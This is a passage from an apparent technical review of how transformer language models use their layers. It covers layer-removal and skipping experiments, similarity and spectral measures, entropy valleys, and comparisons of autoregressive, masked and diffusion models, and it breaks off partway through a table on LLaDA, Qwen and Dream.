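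A low exponent α means a *heavy tail*, in which a few directions are much stronger than the rest. If the fourth-largest eigenvalue is 1, α is about 1.7 when the top three are 8, 4 and 2, and about 6.6 when they are 1.3, 1.2 and 1.1.

On this reading, a layer with high similarity and a high exponent is undertrained and does little. A layer with high similarity and an unusually low exponent has trained strongly, but a few directions dominate it. This interpretation rests on heavy-tailed self-regularisation theory, which starts from the observation that training creates correlations between weights and that well-trained networks often have heavy-tailed spectra. The theory also assumes the converse, that a heavier tail indicates more learning. Even if it does, the exponent describes the weights and cannot show whether a particular prediction depends on the layer.

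The formula also returns an exponent even when the eigenvalues don't follow a power law. *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (2022) found no power-law tail in most of the spectra it examined, though these came from older networks, not language models. With a true power law, the estimate changes little with the range of eigenvalues used, so researchers should try several values of k.

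Hu, Goel and colleagues (2025) show in *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias* that the shape of a matrix's spectrum also depends on its ratio of rows to columns, even for random matrices, so a well-trained layer with a long, narrow matrix can look undertrained. They correct for this by cutting every matrix into pieces with the same ratio. The bias should matter little when comparing the same type of matrix at different depths of one model, since the shapes match, but it matters more when comparing attention matrices with MLP matrices, or models with different proportions.

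### Does similarity predict the damage from removal?

Hinostroza and colleagues tested block influence by removing each of 28 middle layers from Pythia, Mistral and OLMo and measuring accuracy on ten datasets. Removing layers with higher block influence tended to reduce accuracy more, but the correlation was only 0.46 in Pythia, 0.23 in Mistral and 0.15 in OLMo. Removing OLMo's layer 16, which had low block influence, lowered accuracy by 66% on average.

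Block influence gave the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases, but with 28 ranks even a good measure will often be off by one or two. It was substantially wrong in 53.6% of cases.

The damage also depended on the task. Removing OLMo's layer 14 reduced accuracy by about 41% on a set of maths problems and by about 1% on a set of programming tasks. Block influence varied much less between datasets.

Cosine similarity did better at choosing a group of layers to remove. When Hinostroza and colleagues removed 25% of Llama 3 8B, average accuracy on eight benchmarks fell from 70.0% to 60.1% with layers chosen by cosine similarity, and to 47.1% with layers chosen by their measured effect on perplexity. Choosing layers by their measured effect on accuracy gave 65.0% when the method used training examples from the same eight benchmarks, but only 50.2% when it used general web text. Cosine similarity took about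 nine minutes, compared with several hours for the other methods.

But block influence can fail suddenly. *SimDiff* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared it with a score that also includes the size of each layer's update. The table gives the average accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on eight benchmarks and uses the version of SimDiff based on squared updates.

| Layers removed, of 32 | Chosen by block influence | Chosen by SimDiff |
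|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| 4 | 56.5% | 56.6% |
| 6 | 52.8% | 53.0% |
| 8 | 36.8% | 49.0% |
| 10 | 39.2% | 43.4% |
| 12 | 38.7% | 38.8% |

Removing eight layers instead of six lowered performance by 16 points with block influence and by four with SimDiff. Part of SimDiff's advantage may come from tuning, because the method chooses how to weight similarity and update size by pruning the model and measuring perplexity. Update size alone was not reliable either. In the version based on absolute changes, performance collapsed when update size received 90% of the weight.

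Block influence compares only neighbouring layers. *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) computes the cosine similarity between every pair of layers, groups similar layers, and spreads the removals across the groups. After seven of the 36 layers in Qwen3-8B were removed, average perplexity rose from 14 to 28 with this method and to 263 with block influence. Accuracy was 56.7% with this method and 51.5% with block influence. On Llama 3.1 8B, the method again gave better perplexity, but accuracy was almost the same (57.2% and 57.1%). How researchers use similarity can therefore matter as much as the similarity values, and better perplexity may not bring better task accuracy. Yun and colleagues did not test multi-step maths, and they caution that layers with similar activations may not perform the same function.

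The damage that similarity is meant to predict also depends on how it is measured. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*, removed seven layers from Llama 3.1 8B after testing each layer separately. Average perplexity on three text datasets rose from 10 to 21 when they chose the layers by their effect on perplexity, and to 166 when they chose them by their effect on commonsense questions. They used one random seed, but the choice of seed probably does not explain a gap this large. A layer is redundant only for a particular purpose, so a study that calls layers redundant should name the task and the data.

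### Reporting the numbers

A comparison of depth usage should include the full curve for each measure, since readers can compute a depth score or a threshold from a curve but cannot recover the curve from either. At a minimum, it should include one measure of how much each layer changes the stream and one of what happens without the layer. For cosine similarity and CKA, it should also give the values without the largest channel. Researchers should fix any threshold in advance and show how the result changes with the threshold.

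Depth scores can vary between prompts and between training runs, and researchers need to measure the two kinds of variation separately. Csordás and colleagues used 20 examples for each difficulty level when they computed depth scores. Resampling such a set many times and recomputing the score each time would show how much the score depends on the chosen prompts. To compare training objectives, researchers also need the spread across several training runs for each objective, which takes a lot of compute for large models but is feasible for small ones.

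A summary of depth usage needs both an absolute and a relative figure. If accuracy levels off at layer 20 in a 28-layer model and at layer 40 in a 56-layer one, the relative depth is 0.71 in both, but the larger model takes 20 more layers to get there and has 16 layers left instead of eight. A reader given only the relative figure would miss this difference, and one given only the absolute figure could conclude that the larger model uses a greater share of its layers.

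## What the tests find in autoregressive language models

Most research on depth usage has studied autoregressive models, which are the baseline for the other objectives. In most of the models tested, layers in the first half pass results on to later layers and later tokens, while layers in the second half mainly adjust the prediction at their own position. Researchers disagree about whether harder problems use more layers. The weak effect of late layers may come partly from where the architecture places its normalisation, which is chosen separately from the training objective.

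### An early account in four stages

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. Most of these changes preserved 72% to 95% of the original top predictions, and swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one. Deleting or moving the first layer ruined the predictions. From these results, lens readouts and a count of specialised neurons, they proposed four stages:

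- **Detokenization.** The first layers combine neighbouring tokens that belong to one word or name.
- **Feature engineering.** Layers up to about the middle build features of the text. Probes improve quickly here, but the logit lens's prediction barely does.
- **Prediction ensembling.** From about halfway, many components jointly turn those features into candidate next tokens.
- **Residual sharpening.** The last layers suppress candidates that no longer fit.

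Lad and colleagues offered this as a hypothesis and warned that the boundaries are fuzzy. They measured only how deleting layers changed the final output, so they could not show whether a layer affects the prediction directly or through later layers.

### Llama 3.1 70B

Csordás and colleagues separated those two possibilities with the skipping protocol, mostly using ten random GSM8K problems and the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B. They first compared the size of each update with the size of the stream it is added to. This ratio is fairly steady through the first half of the model, then drops sharply near the middle, especially for attention. It rises again only in the last few layers. At about the same depth as the drop, the cosine similarity between the update and the stream changes from mostly negative to positive. They interpret this as a switch from erasing features to strengthening them.

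The skipping results also differ between the two halves:

| What changes | After skipping a first-half layer | After skipping a second-half layer |
|---|---|---|
| Later layers' updates, at any position | strongly | weakly |
| Output, at any position | strongly | about as strongly |
| Later layers' updates, at later positions only | strongly | hardly at all, except for a few layers near the top |
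| Output, at later positions only | strongly | much less |

A late layer therefore matters for predicting the next token, but other layers and positions make little use of what it adds. It resembles layer 3 in the invented four-layer model, whose contribution favoring present-tense verbs went straight to the output head.

Late layers have fewer layers after them, so some decline would appear in any model. But the number of remaining layers falls by only one at each step, so it poorly explains a sharp drop near the middle. Taking the maximum effect also strengthens the result, because one strong effect anywhere in the ten problems would have raised a late layer's score, though ten maths problems are a narrow sample.

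The local variant of the test, which stops a change from passing through intermediate layers, found strong direct links across positions between only a few pairs of layers, which were often far apart. Csordás and colleagues suggest that these layers include *induction heads*, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it.

They also applied the logit lens, whose predictions start to approach the model's final ones at about the depth where skipping a layer stops affecting later tokens. This is weaker evidence than the skipping tests because the logit lens is unreliable in early layers.

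### How far the pattern extends

Llama 3.1 8B and 405B gave similar results. In the instruction-tuned 70B model, all layers had somewhat more effect on later predictions, but the contrast between the halves remained. That contrast was weaker in Qwen 3 8B and 14B.

In Qwen 3 32B, by contrast, the early layers hardly built on one another's results from previous positions. Information from earlier tokens began to combine only around layer 40, where a single layer drew on the output of many layers before it. The late updates were larger relative to the stream than the early ones. Qwen lacked Llama's strong first half, but its late layers also had little effect on later predictions.

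In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurements of update size and direction on GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama models. In most of them, updates again became smaller relative to the residual stream and more aligned with it in later layers. In Phi-1, updates became less aligned with the stream in later layers.

### Do deeper models compute anything new?

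If a 48-layer model uses its extra layers for new kinds of computation, a 28-layer model's activations should predict some of its layers badly. Csordás and colleagues tested this with Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 14B, which have those depths and share a tokenizer. They trained a linear map f from every layer of the small model to every layer of the large one, 1,344 maps in all, and measured the relative error:

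error = ‖h(large) − f(h(small))‖ / ‖h(large)‖

Layers in the small model best predicted layers at about the same relative depth in the large one. The researchers conclude that the larger model mostly spreads the same computation over more layers.

Some of that diagonal is expected whatever the middle layers do, because both models start from the same tokens and end by predicting the next one. The error also depends mainly on the largest components of the stream, so new computation in small components would barely raise it. The maps are good evidence that the two models work in a similar order, but only weak evidence that the larger one computes nothing new. Csordás and colleagues tested only this pair, and the test took 80 GPU-days.

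Hu and colleagues applied their three definitions of effective depth to twelve Qwen 2.5 models. They report that effective depth grows with the model but remains a stable share of its layers. For the base models on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible sentence endings, effective depth under the cosine rule was 61%, 61%, 58% and 69% of the layers as size rose from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Under the divergence rule, it was 75%, 86%, 85% and 95%, which is hard to call stable, and Hu and colleagues note a mild upward trend in the lens measures. The 1.5B and 7B models both have 28 layers, so the comparison covers only three depths.

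They also compared base models with versions trained to follow instructions and versions trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning. The table gives the layer, counting from 0, where the cosine turns positive. It omits the two smaller sizes because their base models are specialised for maths and so do not match the instruction-tuned ones. AIME24 is a set of difficult competition problems for high-school students.

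| Model | Layers | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B base | 48 | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| 14B instruction-tuned | 48 | 27 | 32 | 30 |
| 14B reasoning | 48 | 26 | 30 | 30 |
| 32B base | 64 | 43 | 46 | 46 |
| 32B instruction-tuned | 64 | 43 | 46 | 43 |
| 32B reasoning | 64 | 42 | 42 | 46 |

At these two sizes, the reasoning models crossed the threshold at the same layer as the base models or slightly earlier, under all three definitions and on all three tasks. Hu and colleagues infer that reasoning models improve by working through longer texts rather than by computing more deeply for each token. These reasoning models learned by imitating another model's reasoning, so the result may not hold for models that learned to reason through reinforcement learning.

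### Do harder problems use more layers?

To add 5 and 7 and then multiply the result by 3 in a single pass, a model has to finish the addition in an earlier layer than the multiplication. Problems with more steps should therefore use later layers, unless the model has learned a shortcut.

Csordás and colleagues found no sign that models use more of their depth on harder problems. They computed depth scores for maths problems at each difficulty level of the MATH dataset and for MQuAKE questions, which require chaining several facts. The scores did not rise with difficulty or with the number of facts. They also applied residual erasure to single examples. In an arithmetic question, Llama 3.1 8B used the numbers from early and late steps until about the same layer, near the middle. Qwen 3 models used the tokens through more layers, but the number of layers again did not depend on the step.

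Hu and colleagues' table supports the same conclusion. The threshold usually comes a few layers later on GSM8K than on HellaSwag. It comes no later on AIME24 than on GSM8K, although AIME24 is far harder. Since HellaSwag is ordinary prose and the other two are maths, the small shift may reflect the type of text.

Curth and colleagues controlled difficulty more tightly and did find some adaptation. Their stories consist of 2 to 10 statements such as "John has a sister named Elizabeth", and each additional statement adds one step to the chain of relationships. The model has to name the relationship between two people in one token, so the whole answer comes from a single pass. They generated 100 stories for each length and used the logit lens to read predictions at the last position.

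In most smaller models, accuracy began to rise at the same layer for short and long stories. In several larger ones, including Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4-Reasoning, it rose several layers earlier for short stories. Late layers can also make an answer worse. Phi-4-Reasoning reached up to 50% accuracy on ten-step stories in its middle layers but fell to 10% at the output, where it often predicted a blank to fill in instead of an answer. Curth and colleagues think the unfamiliar prompt format may be partly responsible.

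To trace how information moved between positions, they used *causal patching*:

1. Take a story and change one relationship, for example "brother" to "father", so that the model's answer changes.
2. Run the changed story, but at one position and one layer, insert the activations from the original story.
3. Check whether the original answer returns.

Inserting the activations at the changed word works in early layers, until other positions have received the word's information. Inserting them at the last position works only after that information has arrived there. In longer stories, inserting them at the changed word stopped working at an earlier layer, so the model had started combining the statements earlier. Inserting them at the last position also began to work at an earlier layer, but this did not happen again in stories with more varied relationships. Each setting used at most 30 stories.

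Curth and colleagues suggest that Hu and colleagues missed these differences because their tasks defined difficulty loosely and their measures averaged over many tokens. The disagreement with Csordás and colleagues may also be smaller than it looks, because a model that handles longer chains by starting in an earlier layer can use more layers while its depth score stays the same or falls.

Using the tuned lens, Gupta and colleagues found that when a factual answer has several tokens, such as "New York City", the first becomes a leading candidate much deeper in the network than the others. When the model predicts "York", "New" is already in its input, which makes the prediction easier. This shows that easy predictions can be read from earlier layers, although the remaining layers still run. The experiment does not test whether a model spreads a longer calculation over more layers.

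### Training on the answer alone

An autoregressive model is trained to predict every token, including unpredictable ones. In "What is 37 × 4?", the numbers are arbitrary, but they count toward the loss as much as the answer does. Csordás and colleagues suspected that modelling this uncertainty takes up layers that could otherwise help compute the answer.

They trained transformers from random weights on arithmetic questions, with the loss either on every token, as usual, or on the answers only. They did the same with MoEUT, which runs a shared set of layers repeatedly, so that a skill learned for an early step is also available at a later one. In residual-erasure tests, the standard transformer with the usual loss made little use of its second half, like the large language models. It used more of its layers when trained on answers only. MoEUT used more layers than the standard transformer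 under either loss, especially when trained on answers only.

The loss also affected accuracy on multiplication and division problems longer than those in training:

| Model | Loss on question and answer | Loss on answer only |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 41% | 48% |
| MoEUT | 36% | 63% |

Masked and diffusion models also leave part of the text out of the loss, but they change the input and usually the attention direction too. This experiment kept both the same, so the difference must come from the training objective, specifically which tokens counted toward the loss, or from chance variation between training runs. Chance is hard to rule out because the depth results rest on four examples that the researchers inspected by eye, and every model answered one of them incorrectly.

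Using more layers did not reliably improve accuracy on the longer problems either. With the usual loss, MoEUT used more of its layers than the standard transformer but scored five points lower.

All the models trained from scratch used more depth for later steps of a calculation, unlike the pretrained models. Fine-tuning did not reproduce this pattern. After 10,000 training steps on arithmetic, Llama 3.2 3B appeared to use later layers more, but the change affected only the last one or two tokens before the answer. Restricting the loss to the answers made no difference.

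Curth and colleagues had more success fine-tuning GPT-2 and Pythia using only the loss on the answer. When they updated all the weights, the larger models solved longer stories at later layers. When they trained only small matrices added to the attention sublayers (LoRA), the answers became readable at similar depths regardless of story length. Patching showed that both kinds of fine-tuned model combined information over more layers in longer stories.

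The two studies differ in how much fine-tuning changed the model. Curth and colleagues used a learning rate ten times higher than the other study, and full fine-tuning destroyed the models' general language ability. GPT-2 XL's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 14 to over 1,000, whereas with LoRA it stayed between 14 and 15. A model may therefore need to lose much of its earlier training before it reorganises its layers. The fully fine-tuned models also did worse than the LoRA models on stories of 11 to 15 steps, possibly because they already used all their layers for shorter stories and had none left for the extra steps.

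### Why late layers have weak effects

*The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2025) attributes weak late layers to pre-layer normalisation. The residual stream grows as each layer adds to it, and this growth weakens the late layers.

An update of a given size changes the residual stream's direction less when the stream has a larger norm. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) notes that trained models produce larger outputs in later layers, but in Llama 3.1 70B these outputs grow more slowly than the stream.

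A long stream also makes the next layers less responsive. A sublayer computes y = x + f(Norm(x)), and its derivative is

dy/dx = I + f′(Norm(x)) · Norm′(x)

I is the identity matrix, which passes a change along untouched. The other term is the sublayer's response. Normalisation divides by σ, the standard deviation of the stream's entries, so Norm′(x) is proportional to 1/σ. In a 12-layer model with 130 million parameters, Sun and colleagues measured a variance of up to 175 at the last layer, or a σ of about 13. A small change in the stream there reaches f at about a thirteenth of its strength at a σ of 1. The layer then behaves almost like the identity, which fits the small propagated effects among late layers.

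Sun and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions about the weights and activations, the variance grows at least linearly and at most exponentially with depth. Their bound on how strongly the output can respond to the input levels off as layers are added in the exponential case, but keeps rising in the linear case. The proof does not establish which case describes a trained model, so it supports the direction of the effect but not its size.

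They also cite the similarity of neighbouring layers as evidence that late layers do little, but accumulating updates can produce this similarity by itself. They measure angular distance, which is 0 for vectors pointing the same way and 0.5 for vectors at right angles, and find that nearly half the layers of Qwen3-8B are less than 0.2 from the layer before. If every update had length 1 and was at right angles to all earlier ones, the distance between neighbouring layers would fall below 0.2 at the third update and to about 0.05 after 40.

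*The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* makes this point for whole networks. It gives the name "effective depth" to a different quantity from Hu and colleagues' threshold, an estimate of how many distinct states the stream passes through:

D = L / (1 + 2 · Σ (1 − k/L) · ρ(k)), summed over k from 1 to L − 1

Here ρ(k) is the average CKA between layers k apart. If all the states were unrelated, D would equal L. But if the updates are unrelated and the stream adds them up, D is 2L/(L + 1), which is below 2 at any depth and about 1.94 for 32 layers. A value near 2 therefore does not mean that a model uses only two layers. Fifteen of the 16 autoregressive models tested fell below 2L/(L + 1), most by 20% to 44%, largely because their updates were correlated, though correlated updates can still be useful.

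Removing layers is a better test than measuring similarity. Sun and colleagues removed one layer at a time from DeepSeek-7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama 2 13B and found that most layers after about the 18th had little effect on scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

Growth of the stream is probably not the full explanation. It would be expected to produce a gradual decline rather than the sharp drop in Llama 3.1 70B, and it does not explain the larger late updates in Qwen 3 32B. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* reports that a modification intended to limit the growth lowered the depth score of a 1.7-billion-parameter model instead of raising it.

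The most direct test of the role of normalisation compares two 130-million-parameter autoregressive models that differ only in where they normalise. One uses pre-layer normalisation, and the other uses *post-layer normalisation*, which rescales the stream after each addition and so keeps it from growing. With pre-layer normalisation, Sun and colleagues could remove almost any single layer after the first with little loss on a set of easy science questions. With post-layer normalisation, removing early layers did little harm, but removing deep layers did more. The two designs reached nearly equal perplexity (26.7 and 27.0) in a separate comparison at this size, so a difference in quality is unlikely to explain the contrast. Training with post-layer normalisation failed at 250 million parameters and above, so the test is limited to small models.

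This matters for comparisons between objectives because BERT uses post-layer normalisation. In BERT-Large, removing deep layers did more damage than removing early ones, the reverse of the pattern in large autoregressive models. Masked training may not be the cause, since the small pair showed the same reversal with next-token prediction in both models.

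## Comparing autoregressive and masked models

Most comparisons of autoregressive and masked text models examine the layers with probes or similarity measures. They find differences in where information is easiest to extract, but the models usually differ in attention direction as well as training objective. Very few experiments test which layers a masked text model needs.

### Early probing studies

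BERT became the standard subject for layer-wise probing soon after its release. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) probed its 24-layer version for eight linguistic properties. From the lower layers to the higher ones, the probes could identify parts of speech first, then phrases, grammatical relations, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Syntactic information was concentrated in a few layers, while information about meaning was spread across most of the network.

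Tenney and colleagues located each property in two ways. The first gave the probe a weighted mix of all layers and treated the learned weights as a measure of where the information was. The second added one layer at a time and recorded how much the probe improved. Most of the improvement came in layers 1 to 7, but the weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. They think probes can solve many examples using only the early layers because shallow cues are enough.

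The learned weights are also unreliable for comparing models. In XLNet, a relative of BERT, the embeddings are much shorter vectors than the activations of later layers, so a probe may give them a large weight merely to compensate for their size. Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*, avoided this problem by applying description-length probing to each layer separately. They compared 12-layer versions of three models:

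- BERT recovers masked tokens.
- XLNet predicts tokens one after another in random orders.
- ELECTRA detects which tokens a helper network has replaced.

Across five properties, XLNet encoded linguistic information mostly in earlier layers than BERT did, and ELECTRA mostly in deeper ones. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that BERT and XLNet lose some of this information near the top because they have to turn their activations back into specific tokens, which ELECTRA does not. This explanation is plausible, but XLNet also has a different attention design, so its training objective may not be the only reason it differs from BERT.

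Voita and colleagues controlled the comparison better by training a left-to-right model, a masked model and a translation model with the same six-layer architecture, data and initial weights. They then estimated how much information the vector at each position carried about its input token. This information declined with depth in the left-to-right model, but in the masked model it declined and then recovered in the top two layers. The recovery may not be specific to masked training, however. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that linear probes for the input token also do worst around the middle layers of large language models.

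The masked model's activations were more similar to the translation model's than to the left-to-right model's. Voita and colleagues mention two possible reasons. The masked and translation models both use bidirectional attention, and both focus on the current token rather than the next one.

In a perturbation test, they also stopped all other positions from attending to a chosen token at one layer and measured how much the vectors at those positions changed. Rare tokens had an unusually strong influence at every layer of the left-to-right model, but not in the lower layers of the masked model. This effect disappeared when they retrained the left-to-right model with 10% of its input tokens replaced at random. The retrained model kept its causal attention and next-token loss, so input corruption probably explains this difference between the objectives.

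### Middle layers and text embeddings

The best-known recent comparison is *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025), which scored text embeddings (vectors that represent a whole text) from every layer of several models. The 32 tasks included classification, clustering and judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. The models included BERT, the autoregressive transformers Pythia and Llama 3, and Mamba, an autoregressive model that uses a recurrent mechanism instead of attention.

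In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last layer. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. This held for all architectures, so a strong middle layer is not specific to autoregressive training.

Later layers can make activations more useful for predicting tokens even while making them less useful to a linear probe. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo et al., 2025) compared two readouts on the same multiple-choice science questions. A linear probe did best between 25% and 75% of the way through the layers. The models' own answers, read with the logit lens, barely improved until about halfway and then kept improving to the end.

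### Entropy and the mid-depth valley

To explain why middle layers do well, Skean and colleagues measured how widely the activations spread over different directions. For one text, let Z be a table with one row per token, containing that token's activations. Let λ(1), λ(2), … be the eigenvalues of ZZᵀ, each of which measures how much of the table's total squared length lies along one direction. Dividing by their sum gives shares p(i) that add up to 1, and the *prompt entropy* is

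S = −Σ p(i) · log p(i)

They typically use this version, a special case of a more general formula. Suppose a text has four tokens whose vectors all have the same length. If the vectors are at right angles to one another, each share is 1/4 and the entropy is ln 4, or 1.39. If they form two pairs of identical vectors, with the pairs at right angles to each other, the entropy is 0.69. If all four are identical, it is 0.

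A *valley* is a stretch of middle layers where the entropy is lower than in the layers before and after. Skean and colleagues interpret it as compression, in which the model discards detail and keeps what matters. On Wikipedia text, Pythia-410M had a deep valley, while BERT's entropy stayed high throughout.

They also tested whether the activations change when the text contains small errors. They made two corrupted copies of each text by splitting words and adding typing mistakes, then checked how easily the copies could be matched. The three *invariance measures* do this in different ways:

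- InfoNCE is the loss for picking out the matching copy from a set of texts.
- LiDAR compares the variation between texts with the variation between copies of one text.
- DiME compares correctly matched copies with random pairings.

The measures correlate with embedding quality, but how strongly depends on the model. DiME correlated most strongly with task scores across Pythia's layers, while LiDAR and the entropy of whole-text averages correlated most strongly across BERT's. Each correlation uses only one model's layers, and two curves that change smoothly with depth can easily correlate without one causing the other.

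### The image-model test

If the valley comes from autoregressive training, it should also appear in autoregressive models of other data. Skean and colleagues therefore compared five image transformers, which split a picture into patches and process them like tokens.

| Model | Training task | Where probe accuracy is highest |
|---|---|---|
| ViT | Predict human labels | Final layers |
| BEiT | Recover masked patches | Final layers |
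| MAE | Recover masked patches | Final layers |
| DINOv2 | Match altered views of an image | Final layers |
| AIM | Predict the next patch | Intermediate layers |

AIM also had an entropy valley in its middle layers. Skean and colleagues conclude that the training objective, not the type of data, is the main cause. Other researchers already cite this as an established result, for example in *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026).

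The comparison makes it unlikely that valleys occur only in text models. But among models trained with masking, the final layer gives strong features in image models and weaker ones in BERT, so the training objective alone does not determine which layer gives the best features.

### Other explanations for the valley

AIM is the only autoregressive model of the five. The other four use bidirectional attention and have training tasks with little in common, so the attention pattern could explain their similarity just as well as the absence of next-patch prediction. Skean and colleagues also explain BERT's high entropy in terms of attention, because BERT has access to the whole text at once and so has less need to discard information.

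Mamba is evidence against the claim that autoregressive training is enough to produce a deep valley. It has 370 million parameters, close to Pythia's 410 million, and both models predict the next token. Yet Skean and colleagues describe its curves as flatter than Pythia's, with less compression in the middle. Their figure captions are inconsistent, though, because they group Mamba with Pythia as having pronounced changes in one and describe Mamba as more stable in another.

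Model size and training also affect entropy. Among Pythia models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters, the larger ones had deeper valleys, and entropy in the middle layers fell steadily during training. BERT-base, the BERT model in the comparison, has only about 110 million parameters. Later training can raise or lower entropy. Converting Llama 3 to bidirectional attention and training it without labels to produce embeddings raised its entropy, but a version with further supervised training had lower entropy than the original.

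The valley may not reflect compression of most tokens. Entropy weights each token by its squared length, so one very long vector can dominate it. For example, 100 token vectors of length 1, all at right angles to one another, have an entropy of 4.6. If the first vector grows to length 100, it accounts for 99% of the total squared length and the entropy falls to 0.1, even though the other 99 vectors haven't changed.

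Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the original study, found that this happens in real models. In six autoregressive transformers, the first token's vector became thousands of times longer in the early layers, just as the entropy dropped. When they removed what the first layer's MLP in Llama 3 8B added at that position, entropy stayed near 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. In Pythia-410M, the vector grows in several steps, and removing all of them eliminated the valley.

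Measurements inside Pythia's layers fit this explanation. Skean and colleagues found the strong drop in the residual stream, while the normalised inputs to attention and the outputs of the sublayers often showed only mild compression. Normalisation removes differences in vector length, so the middle layers may receive much more varied inputs than the drop in the residual stream suggests.

This kind of valley could hardly form in BERT under any training objective, because post-layer normalisation prevents one token's vector from becoming thousands of times longer than the others, which Pythia's pre-layer normalisation allows. But normalisation probably does not explain the image result, because ViT and most of its successors normalise before each sublayer, as Pythia does.

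Attention direction might matter here because, under causal attention, the first position attends only to itself. Its vector is the same in every text that starts with the same token, so it is a convenient place for a large constant. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues did not test masked models, so this remains a hypothesis. A useful next step would be to measure entropy in the Ettin pairs from Weller and colleagues, with and without the first token. Measuring without the first token would show whether the other tokens are also compressed.

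### Newer masked models

In *Where meaning lives*, 58 properties of words, such as how concrete or emotionally positive they are, could be read from a slightly wider range of layers in the five encoders than in the five autoregressive models. But individual models differed more than the two groups did. Several autoregressive models had ranges as wide as the encoders', and some encoders had clear peaks in the middle layers.

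The size of the difference between encoders and autoregressive models near the output depends heavily on how the researchers score the probes. With raw scores, the best layer was in the last fifth of the network for 30% of model–property combinations in encoders and 0.5% in autoregressive models. Subtracting the score on shuffled labels changed these figures to 7% and 0.9%. The autoregressive models were also far larger, with 14 to 32 billion parameters compared with at most 570 million for the encoders.

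Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026), in *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, kept model size and data fixed by training two copies of a 22-layer French version of ModernBERT, a recent masked encoder, on the same biomedical text. One copy used masked training throughout, while the other used next-token prediction with causal attention for 10 billion tokens and then masked training for 1 billion.

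To find out where the copies differed, the researchers computed 1 − CKA at each layer and divided it by the same figure for two masked-only runs with different random seeds. The ratio was between 5 and 44 in layers 0 to 7 and close to 1 in the later layers. The later layers also differed a lot, but only about as much as they did between the two masked-only runs. Without the seed comparison, the researchers could easily have attributed those differences to next-token training.

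They also repeated the causal phase with some layers frozen, meaning those layers still ran but their weights could not change. The scores are averages over eight French biomedical tasks, and higher is better.

| Training | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Masked throughout | 58.9 |
| Causal phase, no layers frozen | 61.6 |
| Causal phase, layers 0–7 frozen | 59.3 |
| Causal phase, layers 8–14 frozen | 61.2 |

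Almost all of the benefit required changes in the first eight layers, but it isn't necessarily stored there. Copying those layers from the causal-phase model into the masked-only one slightly lowered the score on a test task, while copying layers 8 to 14 recovered 35% of the gap between the two models. The layers had apparently adapted to one another during training.

This is the clearest evidence that switching between these training methods has different effects on layers at different depths. It does not isolate the effect of the loss, because the attention direction changed at the same time. Touchent and de la Clergerie attribute the effect to the number of predictions, since next-token training makes a prediction at every position and their masked training did so at 30% of them. They could test this by repeating the causal phase with the loss on only 30% of positions.

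*Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (2025) is another controlled comparison, at 100 billion training tokens. Training first on next-token prediction and then on masked tokens worked better than masked training alone. This result is about the finished models' performance and does not show how they divide computation between layers.

### Skipping and reordering layers

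There is little perturbation evidence for masked text models. *Transformer Layers as Painters* (2024) is one of the few studies to apply the same changes to a masked model (BERT) and an autoregressive one (Llama 2 7B). The researchers left the first and last layers in place and altered a progressively larger block of layers in the middle. They skipped the block, replaced each of its layers with a copy of the central layer, ran its layers in reverse or random order, or ran them all on the same input and averaged the results.

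Changing the order of the layers reduced performance gradually, and random orders did less harm than a full reversal. Running the layers in parallel did less harm than skipping them but more than reversing them. The exception was GSM8K, where running layers in parallel caused a much sharper decline, perhaps because multi-step arithmetic depends on computations done in sequence.

These results suggest that a model can tolerate rearranged middle layers without autoregressive training. They cannot show which model is more tolerant, because the two were tested on different benchmarks with different scoring scales. The study also measured only final performance, so it cannot separate a layer's direct effect on the prediction from its effect on later layers.

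The experiments that removed single layers from BERT-Large have the same limitation, and amnesic probing removed linguistic properties rather than layers. Researchers have traced how the effects of skipping layers propagate in masked protein models, but apparently not yet in masked text models.

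## Comparing autoregressive and diffusion models

Researchers have directly compared the effect of skipping layers in diffusion and autoregressive language models, but not in masked and autoregressive ones. With six layers skipped, the native diffusion model LLaDA-8B kept most of its accuracy, while the autoregressive Qwen2.5-7B lost nearly all of its accuracy. LLaDA's early layers also change the residual stream unusually little. But LLaDA is only one model, it differs from Qwen in more than its training objective, and diffusion models adapted from autoregressive ones behave differently.

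### Skipping layers in LLaDA, Qwen and Dream

Goel and colleagues chose which layers to skip separately for each model:

1. Run prompts through the model and compute the cosine similarity between the residual stream before and after each layer.
2. Rank the layers from most to least similar.
3. Go down the ranking and select each layer, unless one of its neighbours is already selected.
4. Stop at the chosen number of layers.

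They then ran the models without those layers and without retraining. The table gives retention on GSM8K, with the full model's accuracy in the first row.

| Layers skipped | LLaDA instruct | Qwen2.5 instruct | Dream base | Dream instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 79% | 62% | 74% | 80% |
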